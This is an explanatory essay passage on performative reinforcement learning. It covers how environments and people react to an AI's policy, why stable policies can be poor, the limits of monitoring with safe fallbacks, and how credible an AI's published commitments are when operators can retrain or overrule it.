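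In one of Mandal's examples, an AI has to get through several stages, say ten, and chooses between two actions at each. At each stage, one action is safe and the other fails, say, 10% of the time. The environment responds to the AI's policy by setting which action is safe so that the policy does as badly as possible. An AI that always chooses the first action survives all ten stages 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time, while one that tosses a coin at each stage survives 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time.

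Suppose the AI varies its policy slightly around the coin toss, so that each action is the safe one half the time. In the environments it has seen, always choosing the first action would have given it a 100% chance of survival in one half and 35% in the other, an average of 67%. Based on this average, the AI should switch to always choosing the first action, but if it did, its chance of survival would fall to 35%.

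Mandal proves that a mixture of policies can always reach a weaker, "local" kind of stability, however people react. But in this example no mixture reaches the "global" kind, which requires that no other policy would have done better in the environments the AI has seen.

A stable policy can also be much worse than the best available one. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) search for the best policy directly, by estimating how small changes in the policy affect results once the environment has responded. They prove that their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps if the environment responds smoothly, the AI's goal includes a large enough reward for acting at random, and the AI visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, whatever its policy. The last condition is incompatible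 with a strict safety specification that forbids some states entirely, such as one in which a town is ruined.

### Watching for trouble and falling back

The engineers could monitor the model's assumptions instead of predicting reactions, and switch to a safe action if an assumption fails. Watching the assumptions is better than watching the final outcome. If the model assumes that the AI won't lead anyone to build on the plain, a jump in building permits would reveal the error years before a large flood did.

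This works only if a safe action still exists when the alarm sounds. Li and colleagues assume that one does, because the bank can always send every application back to human reviewers. But the town may no longer be able to return to its old defences. Before the AI, damage was 10 a year. Once residents expect protection of 6, damage is 8.8 with c = 0.8. If the AI then withdraws its protection, damage becomes

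10 − 0 + 0.8 × 6 = 14.8

until residents adjust, and houses that they have already built may stand for decades. The fallback was safe under the old regime, but not under the one the AI created.

An alarm can also come too late when people react quickly. Suppose a bank's monitor triggers when 5% of depositors have withdrawn unexpectedly, the share doubles every hour, and staff need three hours to respond. By the time they respond, 40% of depositors will have withdrawn.

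People may react to the alarm itself. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if a main index fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule, saying that some investors had sold early as prices neared the limit. American exchanges, whose limits are 7%, 13% and 20%, paused trading four times in March 2020 and kept their rule. Prices were already falling in both countries, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Chinese rule added to the selling. Still, engineers need to model how people react to the fallback as well as to the AI's ordinary policy.

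### Announcing a rule and keeping to it

Lucas argued that people's responses are easier to predict when they know the government's rule. An AI could publish its policy and follow it. Residents would then not have to infer the policy from several dry winters, and the AI would avoid the time inconsistency that leads a government to build levees it had promised not to build.

A published rule is also easier to exploit, because people don't have to guess what it rewards. In one of Mahrous and Di Pietro's examples, halving the cost of manipulation doubles L. If L rises from 0.45 to 0.9, the data the forecaster needs rises from about 3 times the usual amount to 100 times. Randomness can help, as it did for the AI that tossed a coin at each stage. Similarly, a tax office can publish its rules and penalties without announcing whom it will audit.

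An AI's promise is credible only if people expect its operators to leave it in place. Suppose that an AI controls the budget for new levees and promises never to protect new houses on the flood plain. In the earlier example, families gain $3 million if they build and get a levee, and lose $7 million if they build and don't. If q is the chance that the operators retrain or overrule the AI once the houses exist, families build when

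3q − 7(1 − q) > 0

or when q is above 70%. The commitment doesn't have to be perfect to keep them away. But once the houses exist, the operators have the same reason to give in that the government had, and families may well expect them to.

Publishing the AI's code does not remove this problem. In 2016, investors put about $150 million into The DAO, a fund run by a public program on the Ethereum network. An attacker used a flaw in the program to take about a third of the money. The program had followed its published rules, but most of the people running the network adopted new software that reversed the transfer. A minority kept running the old version.

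Operators could make the AI's promise more credible by giving up some control. For example, a law could delay changes to the AI's policy, as Kydland and Prescott suggested for economic rules. But operators also need to be able to correct a faulty AI quickly. If the law allows emergency exceptions, families who expect the operators to use an exception will build anyway. A verifier therefore has to treat the operators' power to change the AI as part of the policy it checks.
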